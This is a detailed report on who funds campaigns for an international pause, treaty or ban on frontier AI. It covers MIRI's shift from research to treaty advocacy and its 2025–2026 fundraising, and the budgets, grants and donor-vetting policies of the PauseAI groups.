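# Who funds campaigns for an international halt, treaty or pause on frontier AI

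## What the campaigns ask for and where AI safety money comes from

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Since 2023, a handful of nonprofits have campaigned for governments to stop or pause the development of such systems, and most of these groups want an international treaty to do so. Their main fear is superintelligence (often written ASI, for artificial superintelligence), which is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The campaigners think that companies could build it soon and that nobody knows how to control it.

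These halt campaigns are a small part of the AI safety field. Most organisations in the field look for ways to make models behave as intended, test models for dangerous abilities, train researchers, or draft rules that would let development continue under supervision. Philanthropy pays for much of this work. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, put climate philanthropy at roughly $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, and estimated in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that this was about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for the whole field, including any money for halt campaigns.

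### Pause, treaty, ban

Campaigners use "halt", "treaty" and "pause" loosely, and one campaign may ask for all three. The demands differ in what they would stop and the conditions under which it could resume.

A conditional pause stops the training of more powerful models until some condition holds. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. PauseAI (2024) also proposed stopping at GPT-4's level, but until people know how to build more powerful systems safely and keep them under democratic control, rather than for a set time. Its limit would cover any model that has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or is likely to exceed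 GPT-4's abilities. PauseAI thinks individual countries should start at once, above all the United States. It also wants a treaty that every UN member state signs, and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve large training runs. In *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the Existential Risk Observatory instead proposes a treaty that sets a condition for starting the pause. Development would continue until government AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable.

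An international agreement to halt superintelligence would target one kind of system and bind states. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada, for example, asks the government to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligent AI. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement promoted by the Future of Life Institute that called for a prohibition until there is both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and strong public support for building it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has gone further and drafted a treaty.

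On 3 September 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill that combines three demands, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, with no condition for lifting the ban. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place, and commit the United States to seeking international agreements. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), called Sanders the first prominent American politician to ask for an outright ban. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

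The proposals differ in which AI systems they cover. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. MIRI's treaty text covers only AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. The first part of the bill's definition therefore includes AI at roughly human level, which may not be far from what companies already sell.

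The line between a pause and a ban is also blurry, so a funder who declines to support "a pause" could be rejecting anything from a six-month halt to a permanent one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in TIME in March 2023 that he had not signed the letter calling for a six-month pause because it was "asking for too little to solve it". MIRI wants development to stop until researchers have solved the alignment problem of how to make a very capable AI pursue the goals people intend, which MIRI's researchers think might take decades. PauseAI concedes that the problem may have no solution, in which case its pause would never end. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a 2026 petition led by online video creators, asks only for a "global slowdown through international agreements".

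### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its draft agreement in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The United States and China would make the deal first, and other countries would join later. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt in one country achieves little, because if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

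Signatories would promise not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone in their territory from building it. Nobody knows how much computing power it would take, so the draft sets conservative limits on training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, but no permission for smaller ones. The 10^24 ceiling is a tenth of PauseAI's and below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

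Checking compliance depends on tracking chips, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips that few factories make. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes how any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility. Inspectors there would confirm that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. States would rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to find hidden clusters. Signatories could use sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military strikes against a country or group that tried to build superintelligence anyway.

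The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They include the restriction because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit on computing power alone would be outdated in a little over four years, because what takes 10^24 FLOP today would then take about 10^22, which is below the monitoring threshold.

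MIRI's researchers acknowledge that under their proposed agreement the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. They would lift the restrictions once alignment research had a record of success over several years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and strong controls on misuse were in place. They also accept that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, which largely explains why the campaigns spend most of their money trying to change minds.

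### The campaign groups

MIRI, in Berkeley, California, started in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky soon came to see such AI as a danger, and MIRI turned to the technical problem of making it safe. By 2020 its leaders had grown pessimistic about that research, and in its 2024 strategy MIRI expected to put policy and communications ahead of research. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made MIRI's case to the general public in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

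PauseAI is a grassroots network that organises protests, recruits volunteers and gets citizens to contact their representatives. It has one international body and several national ones. Outsiders easily confuse them, but each is a separate legal entity, so a gift to one is not a gift to the others. The international body, PauseAI Global, is a Dutch foundation that dates from February 2024, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore founded, lobbies American lawmakers and reports 194 meetings with them, while PauseAI UK lobbies British members of parliament. In 2026 PauseAI Global publicly broke with the American leadership in an email, which a recipient shared on the forum LessWrong as *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*.

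ControlAI's staff ask lawmakers for meetings, explain the risk of extinction and request their public support. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that a team of fewer than 15 people had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, plus more than 90 US congressional offices, and that over 110 British lawmakers back the campaign. ControlAI wants national laws against superintelligence first, and then an international agreement modelled on the treaties that restrain nuclear weapons.

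The legal form of each group affects who can give to it cheaply and what it may do with the money. US tax law supplies the two labels that come up most:

- A 501(c)(3) is a US charity; donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and the law limits its lobbying.
- A 501(c)(4) is a US nonprofit that may lobby without that limit; donors get no deduction.

MIRI and PauseAI US are both 501(c)(3)s. According to ControlAI's *About Us* page, its American arm is a 501(c)(4) and its British arm is a private company limited by guarantee, a common form for British nonprofits. PauseAI Global has Dutch charity status (ANBI), so Dutch donors can claim a tax deduction.

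### The givers

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has made grants in AI safety for about a decade. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The other large individual donor in the field is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and who funds most of the grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). FLI both campaigns and makes grants, largely from an endowment it received as cryptocurrency in 2021. Unusually, it can fund other groups to ask for much the same things it asks for itself. Other individual donors range from people who give PauseAI small sums to people with technology fortunes.

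The donors, advisers and regranting intermediaries in this list have different roles in deciding where money goes. A donor owns the money and makes the final decision on how to use it. An adviser studies the applicants and recommends grants that somebody else pays for. A regranting intermediary collects money from several donors and decides who receives it.

Good Ventures is a donor, and Coefficient Giving is mainly its adviser. Coefficient Giving has written that it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to pursue, such as some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. The lack of a Good Ventures grant therefore does not by itself show whether Coefficient Giving thought little of a campaign's work or Good Ventures did not want its name on it. Coefficient Giving also advises more than 20 other individual donors, whose gifts may follow its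 recommendations without carrying its name. Similarly, SFF recommends grants and Tallinn provides most of the money.

Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund regrant money from donors, and both also advise donors independently of Coefficient Giving. PauseAI Global regrants on a far smaller scale. It plans small grants for volunteers who organise events, and it has helped to pay for PauseAI UK. Anyone who adds up the gifts to halt campaigns could therefore count the same money twice, once as a donation to PauseAI Global and again as income for a national group.

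For most of their existence, the halt campaigns have had to find their main support somewhere other than Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety. Open Philanthropy did support MIRI, but all the grants counted in the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry had arrived by July 2022, before MIRI turned to campaigning. (The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good.) When PauseAI US asked for votes in a donation contest on the same site, it told readers that it had no big funders and that Open Philanthropy would not fund it "for political reasons". That is the applicant's account, and Open Philanthropy may describe its motives differently. Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026, but that gift does not explain how the campaigns were funded before then.

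## How MIRI's turn to treaty advocacy was paid for

Open Philanthropy was MIRI's largest donor while MIRI did technical research, and made its last known grant to MIRI in 2020. MIRI paid for the first three years of its treaty campaign mostly from savings. When those ran low, it went back to donors and raised about $16.3 million between December 2025 and early 2026, more than half of it from Moskovitz.

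### Open Philanthropy's research grants

Open Philanthropy recommended five grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020, totaling $14,756,250, which matches the EA Forum's count of over $14.7 million. The money supported research and training.

Open Philanthropy published a long and mostly unfavourable assessment of MIRI's research with its first grant to the group, $500,000 in 2016. MIRI was then working on "agent foundations", a mathematical programme about how an ideal reasoning system should work. One problem was how to assign sensible probabilities to logical statements that would take too long to check. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and had them reviewed by eight outside academics and four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The reviewers found most of the work difficult but unimpressive. The advisers thought an intelligent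 graduate student without a supervisor might have produced as much in one to three years. They also doubted that solving these problems would reduce the risk by much, particularly if powerful AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the technique behind today's models.

Because of those doubts, Open Philanthropy decided against a larger grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It still saw reasons to give something. Its own verdict might be wrong, because few people had the background to judge such unusual work. MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem since 2001, when hardly anyone else was, and its work might draw more technical people into the field. MIRI's senior staff had also put a lot of time into the review. Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any sum between nothing and $1.5 million a year,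 and it chose the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI".

Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest funder, had doubts about how MIRI communicated seven years before MIRI changed strategy and made communication its main work. One reservation in the 2016 assessment was that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", which Open Philanthropy thought had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. It saw a risk of more harm of that kind. The reservation was about MIRI's effect on scientists, and legislators or readers of a popular book may react differently.

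In October 2017 the support rose to $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy explained that a machine-learning researcher it trusted had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. The outside academics had not seen that result in 2016, because MIRI had not yet written it up. Open Philanthropy had also made several more AI safety grants by then, and worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of the research, but it now thought the work had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget.

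A grant of $150,000 went to MIRI's retraining project, which gave stipends to programmers who wanted to move into AI safety. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years to its 2017 grant, and in 2020 it recommended its largest grant to MIRI, $7,703,750. A committee of staff and outside advisers set both amounts. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, each member proposed a way to divide a fixed budget among several grantees, and the final grants were the averages. Open Philanthropy published almost no new argument for either sum, saying only that the basic pros and cons were much as before. It also admitted that it did not understand these grantees well enough to oversee them properly, and that individual donors sometimes assumed its investigations were deeper than they were.

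The 2020 grant made MIRI heavily dependent on one funder. Together with about $1.06 million still to come from the 2019 grant, it gave MIRI $4.38 million a year for two years, which MIRI (2020) put at roughly 60% of its expected budget. Good Ventures supplied $6,243,750 of the 2020 grant. The remaining $1.46 million was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with Delo, and other funders replaced his contribution.

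There is little sign of Open Philanthropy money after that. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list of lifetime donations last updated on 30 April 2026, lists $15,925,143 from Open Philanthropy, about $1.2 million more than the five grants add up to. A small part of the gap may be the $100,000 that Open Philanthropy gave through MIRI to AI Impacts, a research project. Even if the whole gap were later grants to MIRI itself, it would have paid for only two or three months of MIRI's work.

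### Three years on savings

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020, shortly before its income peaked. Longterm Wiki's *MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute)*, a secondary source, puts MIRI's revenue at $25.6 million in 2021, when it received a large gift of cryptocurrency. MIRI never spent more than $7.7 million a year between 2019 and 2024, so that year's income could pay for more than three years of work. It ran no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025, which it credits to the support it received in 2020 and 2021. Much of its later advocacy spending therefore came from people who had given to a research institute.

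MIRI began changing its strategy in 2023. In a 2024 newsletter, it said it had become less hopeful about alignment research and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to "hit the brakes" on frontier AI for a very long time. During 2023, politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI's leaders expected. Malo Bourgon, previously chief operating officer, became chief executive. MIRI's communications were meant to support its policy work towards a halt, and it kept a smaller research programme partly to support both efforts. By December 2024, MIRI (2024) thought an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research.

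MIRI had planned a fundraiser that month but called it off. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, which is the minimum it likes to keep. This was partly luck, because MIRI's 2024 spending, which it put at $5.6 million, was lower than it had expected, and most of its savings were in stocks and bonds that had done well that year.

MIRI's leaders did not know who would pay for the new work once the savings were gone, or how many of the people who had funded alignment research in 2019 would also want to fund communications and policy. They thought raising money might be easier than before, since more people had heard of the extinction argument and the case for not building superintelligence is simpler than the case for a mathematical research programme. If it was harder, MIRI would have to change its plans drastically and cut back. One reader on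 the EA Forum complained that the update said little about what MIRI had done in 2024 and asked why donors should prefer it to other groups. A member of the communications team agreed that the update lacked detail, said that much of the year had gone into hiring and preparation, and thought it reasonable for donors to wait until MIRI made a proper appeal.

MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and to end the year with $10 million in reserves before any December donations, down from $16 million a year earlier. These figures imply that donations and investment returns covered only about $1.1 million of the year's spending, and reserves covered the other 85% or so. The book and the draft agreement, the most visible results of the new strategy so far, both came out that year.

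Open Philanthropy did not fund the campaign. Its last known grant to MIRI came three years before MIRI turned to treaty advocacy, so the advocacy cannot have ended the grants, though it may have kept them from resuming. MIRI also had less need to ask for funding, since it was living on money it already had.

### What an $8 million budget buys

In its December 2025 appeal, MIRI (2025) projected spending about $8 million in 2026, or upwards of $10 million if it grew fast. It set out to raise $6 million, which, with the $10 million it expected to have, would cover two years at $8 million. Its stretch target was $10 million, which would let it hire faster and try more projects.

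Of the $8 million, about $3.2 million is for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. About two-thirds of the total goes on staff.

MIRI's outreach is mostly done by its communications team, which had roughly seven full-time employees at the end of 2025, including Yudkowsky and Soares. The team's main project that year was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it earned from sales, and does not expect any net income from it. For 2026 the team planned to write less new material and to help people who were already warning their own audiences about AI. It wanted to hire someone to follow AI news and coordinate responses, someone to measure which arguments work, and someone to maintain relations with allied groups and journalists. One result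 is AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis that MIRI started in 2026.

Most of the research money pays for the Technical Governance Team, which drafted the international agreement. MIRI wanted the team to move on to proposals that a sympathetic politician could use at once, such as legislative steps to require tamper-proof monitoring on chips. The team also answers governments' requests for comment and took part in the working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. One of its researchers, Aaron Scher, spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about how to verify an agreement. Some of MIRI's work in 2026 has been close to lobbying material. For example, a memo it updated in October 2026 collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures to show that China is willing to cooperate on AI governance, which directly affects whether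 the agreement MIRI wants is possible. MIRI also still supports a small amount of alignment research.

The budget has no separate line for meetings with policymakers. Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers hold most of these meetings, so the cost is part of their salaries. In its newsletter that month, MIRI (2025) reported that it was spending more and more time with policymakers in Washington and that Bourgon had just testified to the Canadian House of Commons. Outsiders can't tell from these figures how much MIRI spends on persuading governments rather than writing for them.

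It is also hard to tell what the money achieves. MIRI reported that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, but did not name them and conceded that it "remains to be seen" how much of this will lead to action. In the comments under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* on the EA Forum, readers asked why they should choose MIRI over other groups. A reply on MIRI's behalf acknowledged that MIRI meant to try things unlike anything it had done before, so apart from the book, outsiders had little past work by which to judge the new projects. Prospective donors could at least follow the plan easily, whereas Open Philanthropy had struggled to assess MIRI in 2016 because few people could follow the mathematics.

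### The December 2025 fundraiser

MIRI wanted $4.4 million of the $6 million from donors. The other $1.6 million would be a grant from SFF, which would match, dollar for dollar, the first $1.6 million that MIRI raised by 31 December.

Donors gave $1,802,437, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). This earned the whole match but was only 41% of what MIRI had asked donors for. With the match, the fundraiser reached about 57% of its target. MIRI gives two totals, $3,402,437 and $3,409,437. A match of $1,607,000, rounded to $1.6 million in the first total, would explain the $7,000 difference.

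MIRI had received $514,853 before 25 December, less than a third of what it needed for the full match. It received another $1,287,584 from Christmas Day onwards, including $582,427 on 31 December. MIRI believes that many donors gave at the end to secure the match. The first count, in January, is consistent with this, as it came to just over $1.6 million, about the amount needed for the full match. (The total later rose to about $1.8 million, after MIRI added cheques in the post, employers' contributions and other delayed payments.) But American donors who want a tax deduction for the year also have to give by 31 December, so a charity could see a rush in the last week without any match. The match probably helped, but it is unclear from the timing alone how much.

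About 350 people gave an average of roughly $5,150 each. Around 50 of them gave about $5,000 or more, so a typical gift was probably well below the average. The 155 returning donors gave 62% of the money, or about $7,200 each, and the 195 new donors gave 38%, or about $3,500 each. These figures are approximate because MIRI counts all its anonymous donors as one person.

They partly answer the question MIRI had raised a year earlier. Some of the people who had funded alignment research were willing to fund advocacy, and they gave more than the new donors did. But these returning donors were only about 3% of the 4,872 contributors MIRI has had in its history, although many of the others may have stopped giving long before the change of strategy. MIRI also attracted more new donors than returning ones in what was its first fundraiser in six years.

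MIRI called this the best fundraising result in its history, but $3.4 million would have lasted only about five months at its planned budget. MIRI suggested that weak cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 might have held donations down, because cryptocurrency holders had given generously in past boom years. It expected to spend much of 2026 looking for the rest of the money.

### The two gifts of early 2026

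In January 2026 an anonymous donor approached MIRI and offered $2.9 million to complete the $6 million. Shortly afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million. Including the fundraiser, the total is about $16.3 million.

| Source | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10,000,000 | 61.3% |
| Anonymous donor | $2,900,000 | 17.8% |
| About 350 donors to the fundraiser | $1,802,437 | 11.1% |
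| SFF match | $1,600,000 | 9.8% |
| Total | $16,302,437 | 100% |

Two people therefore provided almost four-fifths of the money. The anonymous gift came first and took MIRI past its target, to about $6.3 million. With the $10 million MIRI expected to have at the end of 2025, that made roughly $16.3 million, almost exactly the two years of reserves it wanted. MIRI could have carried out its 2026 plans without Moskovitz's gift, which added another 15 months at the planned rate of spending, or the means to grow faster. MIRI reported that the donations had roughly tripled its reserves and that it would now be much more confident about hiring and ambitious plans.

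Moskovitz most likely gave the money personally. MIRI named him as the donor and thanked him by his first name, without mentioning Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. On MIRI's list of top contributors, Open Philanthropy's total at the end of April 2026 is far too low to include another $10 million. Moskovitz does not appear on that list under his own name, but MIRI lists only donors who want recognition. Coefficient Giving's published grants cannot settle the question because it now shows only selected ones, as a comment in *Eric Dalva's Quick takes* on the EA Forum points out. Moskovitz could still have paid through Good Ventures or another vehicle without MIRI saying so, and Coefficient Giving's staff may have advised him.

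MIRI did not announce any restriction on the gift either. It counted the money towards its general reserves, which suggests that Moskovitz did not tie it to a particular project.

Neither Moskovitz nor MIRI appears to have given a public reason for the gift. Dalva quoted Moskovitz as confirming that "they", apparently his philanthropic organisations, were "surging budgets in 2026 across all categories", so MIRI may have benefited from a general increase in giving as well as from any new interest in a halt. In November 2026, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, Moskovitz gave The New York Times a statement about his early investment in the company. He said that AI was moving too fast and that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing" (Jacobine 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). This is close to MIRI's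 view of the race between companies, but Moskovitz was asking the companies to slow down, whereas MIRI wants governments to stop them by treaty. He made the statement months after the gift, so it does not show why he gave.

The $10 million gift makes MIRI about as dependent on the Moskovitz fortune as it was before its change of strategy. It is larger than any grant Open Philanthropy made to MIRI for research. Spread over two years at the planned budget, it would cover about 62% of MIRI's spending, almost the same share as Open Philanthropy's money covered in 2020 and 2021. Most of that earlier money came from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Unlike Open Philanthropy's first grant, the gift came without a long published assessment.

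By early November 2026 MIRI had announced no new fundraiser and no further gift of this size. Its recent posts were about policy memos, a giveaway of 1,000 electronic copies of the book, and calls from inside the AI industry for a slowdown. If spending has kept to the plan, MIRI will end 2026 with about $18 million, still above its two-year target. It would then have less reason to appeal to small donors than a year earlier.

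## How PauseAI and other grassroots groups raise money

The PauseAI groups have much smaller reserves than MIRI. When PauseAI US appealed for donations in November 2024, it had enough money to last until the end of the year. PauseAI Global had about four months' worth in mid-2026. The movement started with small donations and a lot of unpaid work, and its biggest known grants since then have come from FLI.

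### PauseAI Global

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as a server on Discord, a chat platform. Volunteers did nearly all the work at first, but the group could later afford two contractors. PauseAI Global puts its total budget from 2023 to mid-2026 at under $600,000, or about $200,000 a year. MIRI planned to spend more than 13 times that total in 2026 alone.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) seems to have provided more than half of PauseAI Global's income. According to a second-hand summary of PauseAI Global's funding page, the group has received about €715,000 since 2023, including €422,961 (59%) from FLI in 2025. The cryptocurrency gift that FLI received in 2021 came without conditions, according to the institute's *Finances*.

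The two totals do not match, since €715,000 is about $800,000 at 2025 exchange rates. One may count income and the other spending. PauseAI Global needs at least $300,000 a year, so four months of funding would be about $100,000, or only half of the difference.

PauseAI spends donations on staff, projects, events, software, advertising and legal costs. It reports more than €40,000 in small grants for volunteers' projects. It also lists a Google Ads grant of $10,000 a month. If fully used, the grant would be worth $120,000 a year, more than half of the group's annual cash spending. Google gives free advertising to many charities, so the grant does not mean that Google supports a pause.

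PauseAI Global became a more conventional organisation in December 2025. Maxime Fournes, who had built up the French chapter, took over as chief executive with a small paid team, and Meindertsma moved to the board. The FLI grant probably paid for much of this. All other donors together gave about €292,000 over roughly three years. That is a little under €100,000 a year, not much more than a third of the $300,000 a year that PauseAI Global says it needs just to keep its executive team and hold two training conferences.

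In mid-2026 PauseAI Global sought money to grow as well as survive. With about $1 million a year, it would hire two regional organisers and directors for operations, policy and fundraising, give new chapters start-up money, and expand into Asia, where it has no organised presence. The fundraising director would ensure that it was "never again one grant away from closing". With $3.5 million a year, it would hire five regional organisers instead of two, employ senior lobbyists in places such as Britain and the EU, run its first paid campaigns, and give chapters about ten times as much. Fournes is more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years, but he accepts that whether such a movement would decide anything about AI is a separate question.

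A donor has little evidence about the new central team. PauseAI's most visible successes of early 2026 include a march of about 300 people in London, which it calls the largest AI safety protest so far, and a conference at the European Parliament that eight members attended. Volunteers and chapters had largely planned these events before the new leadership arrived, and the chapters carried them out. PauseAI Global concedes that it can't yet tell how much its new structure adds.

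At least one chapter, PauseAI France, can support itself. It has more than a hundred paying members, employs its own staff, and started ten local groups in the first half of 2026 or shortly before. Membership fees are unusual in AI safety, where nonprofits rely mostly on grants and large gifts.

### PauseAI US

Before founding PauseAI US, Holly Elmore worked as an individual organiser. According to PauseAI US, she could quit her job because of gifts of about $400 to $10,000 from donors connected with Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. The gifts were not tax-deductible because she did not yet have a charity to receive them. Elmore also received an individual grant from Lightspeed, a fast-grants programme, and used it to set up the organisation.

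PauseAI US then received several speculation grants, which are small and fast, from SFF ahead of its main funding round, but got nothing in the main round of 2024. Elmore had not expected that, and until then she had not needed to do much fundraising. In November she appealed to the public through Manifund, a website where donors can fund charitable projects directly, and offered to answer questions on the EA Forum.

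The early grants had evidently raised expectations. Several people with SFF money to give had liked PauseAI US enough to support it quickly, but their support did not guarantee a grant in the main round. A larger organisation could have covered the shortfall, but PauseAI US had only weeks to replace the money and had to seek it from individual donors, who mostly give much smaller amounts.

PauseAI US also sought money through that year's vote on the EA Forum. It thought its main rival was the Animal Welfare Fund, to which Elmore had often given. She argued that a modest prize would help a small political group, which many common sources of charitable money exclude, more than it would help an established fund. This is a reasonable point about the size of the two organisations, but it does not help a voter decide whether protests against AI development do more good than work for animals.

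PauseAI US survived and has since found a larger funder. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026), published in May, records a recommended grant of $200,000, 20 times the largest gifts Elmore started with. FLI says the grant is for raising awareness and building community engagement for "responsible AI development", with the message that nobody should build powerful AI systems until people know how to keep them safe. "Responsible AI development" could describe the aim of almost any AI safety group, but the message amounts to a call for a conditional pause.

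### PauseAI UK and its anonymous donors

PauseAI UK is also short of money. When it asked on Manifund for core funding to cover salaries and other basic costs, it had enough for around three months at its lowest possible spending. It can point donors to an open letter it organised in 2025, signed by 60 policymakers, accusing Google DeepMind of failing to keep its safety commitments. According to PauseAI UK, Google had not let the UK government's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but did so with Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter. The timing is consistent with the letter having helped, though Google may have had other reasons. Several of the members of parliament who signed later spoke in a parliamentary debate that PauseAI UK had helped to organise.

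Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, would rather publish every donation. But in 2026 he said that a large part of the money available to the group came only on condition that it keep the donor's name from the public, and that "beggars can't be choosers".

Miller thinks an honest donor can have good reasons to stay anonymous. An employee of an AI company may be afraid of their employer. Someone who also supports political candidates may worry that super PACs, American political committees that can spend without limit, will attack those candidates on behalf of AI companies. Other donors fund think tanks or quiet lobbying by people who don't want to be associated with street protest, or don't want every other nonprofit asking them for money.

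Secrecy makes it easier for opponents to call PauseAI UK an astroturf campaign, a paid operation that pretends to be a popular movement. Miller takes this seriously enough to list ways it could happen. An investor who had bet against AI companies might hope a campaign for regulation would lower their share prices. An investor who owned shares might pay campaigners to say how powerful the companies' products were, hoping to raise the price. Someone invested in one AI company might want protests against its competitor. An AI company might want regulation it could use to its advantage, and a foreign actor might want stricter British rules to help their own country compete.

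Miller's policy is that PauseAI UK must know who its donors are, even if the public does not. If it did not know, it could hardly do them favours, but Miller rejects this option because outsiders would have no way to check that it really did not know.

PauseAI UK requires anyone who gives it more than £1,000 to supply a name, an email address and a country of residence. It then checks the donor for sanctions, political office and public notoriety. It is mainly concerned about gifts above £10,000, but starts checking at £1,000 because a donor could otherwise split a large gift into smaller ones.

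Donors giving more than £10,000 must also state their nationality, the name on the account, and where the money came from, such as savings from a career or the sale of a company. PauseAI UK asks whether they are acting for somebody else or for a foreign power, whether they will still be solvent after the gift, and whether they have major financial interests in AI, not counting broad investments such as index funds. A large stake in AI does not normally rule out a gift, but the board has to make sure the money comes without restrictions, and will return it if the donor tries to influence strategy.

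The board must approve these donations before PauseAI UK accepts them. The board's members are Miller, Meindertsma, the futurist David Wood and the alignment researcher Jonathan Bostock, and only Miller has ever been paid for PauseAI work. Recommendations from major donor advisers go through a similar process because, Miller reasons, an adviser who can always find somebody to fund a favoured project has about as much influence as a donor.

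These are sensible precautions for a small organisation, but they depend on donors telling the truth, and no outsider reviews the decisions. The board members are all committed to PauseAI and want it to grow, so they have reason both to accept a doubtful gift and to protect the movement's reputation. Miller's best evidence of good faith is the volunteers. He worked for the group for two and a half years before it paid him, and most of its active members will never be paid.

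The policy has drawbacks that no check can remove. PauseAI UK wants people to see a pause as common sense, and Miller finds it "a bit embarrassing" that donors won't say in public that they agree. The group also can't reveal who has *not* given, because there are so few likely donors that someone could work out the names by elimination. This makes fundraising harder, since fundraising advisers first ask whom the group has already approached. It also means that the sources of some of PauseAI UK's income may never become public.

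### Why individuals gave to these groups

Michael Dickens, one of the individual donors to these groups, has written that he chose them partly because he considers policy work more neglected than technical research, so he expects an extra dollar to achieve more there. Many charitable funds also exclude political groups, leaving a funding gap that individuals can fill.

The sums support the claim of neglect, at least for PauseAI Global. Its average of $200,000 a year is less than 0.05% of what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024, even at the low estimate of $450 million.

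But a project can be neglected because it is bad. If experienced funders judged that PauseAI would achieve little, its lack of money is a reason for other donors to hesitate. Dickens's second reason offers another explanation. A fund that refuses all political work turns down good groups along with bad ones, so its refusal is not evidence about their quality. How much weight a donor should put on neglect therefore depends on why the large funders stayed away, and their reasons differed.

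Small donors also had more freedom than large ones. Elmore's first supporters gave to a person who had no organisation and could not offer a tax deduction. An institution would have found that difficult, and deciding whether to make a $400 grant would have cost it a good part of that amount.

PauseAI Global argues that donors should fund a mass movement rather than more experts. In its view, ControlAI and MIRI can persuade a politician that the danger is real, but she will still do nothing if no voters care, because by acting she would lose influence and annoy an industry that her government is courting. PauseAI wants to mobilize those voters. It cites Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with its position at the Brussels conference in February 2026 and said that she needed more public support. She is only one politician, and asking for more public support can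 also be a polite way to put off campaigners, but her answer is what one would expect if PauseAI were right.

If this is true, grassroots groups make other donors' gifts to ControlAI and MIRI more valuable. PauseAI's results would also be very hard to measure, because all the groups would have contributed to any law that passed.

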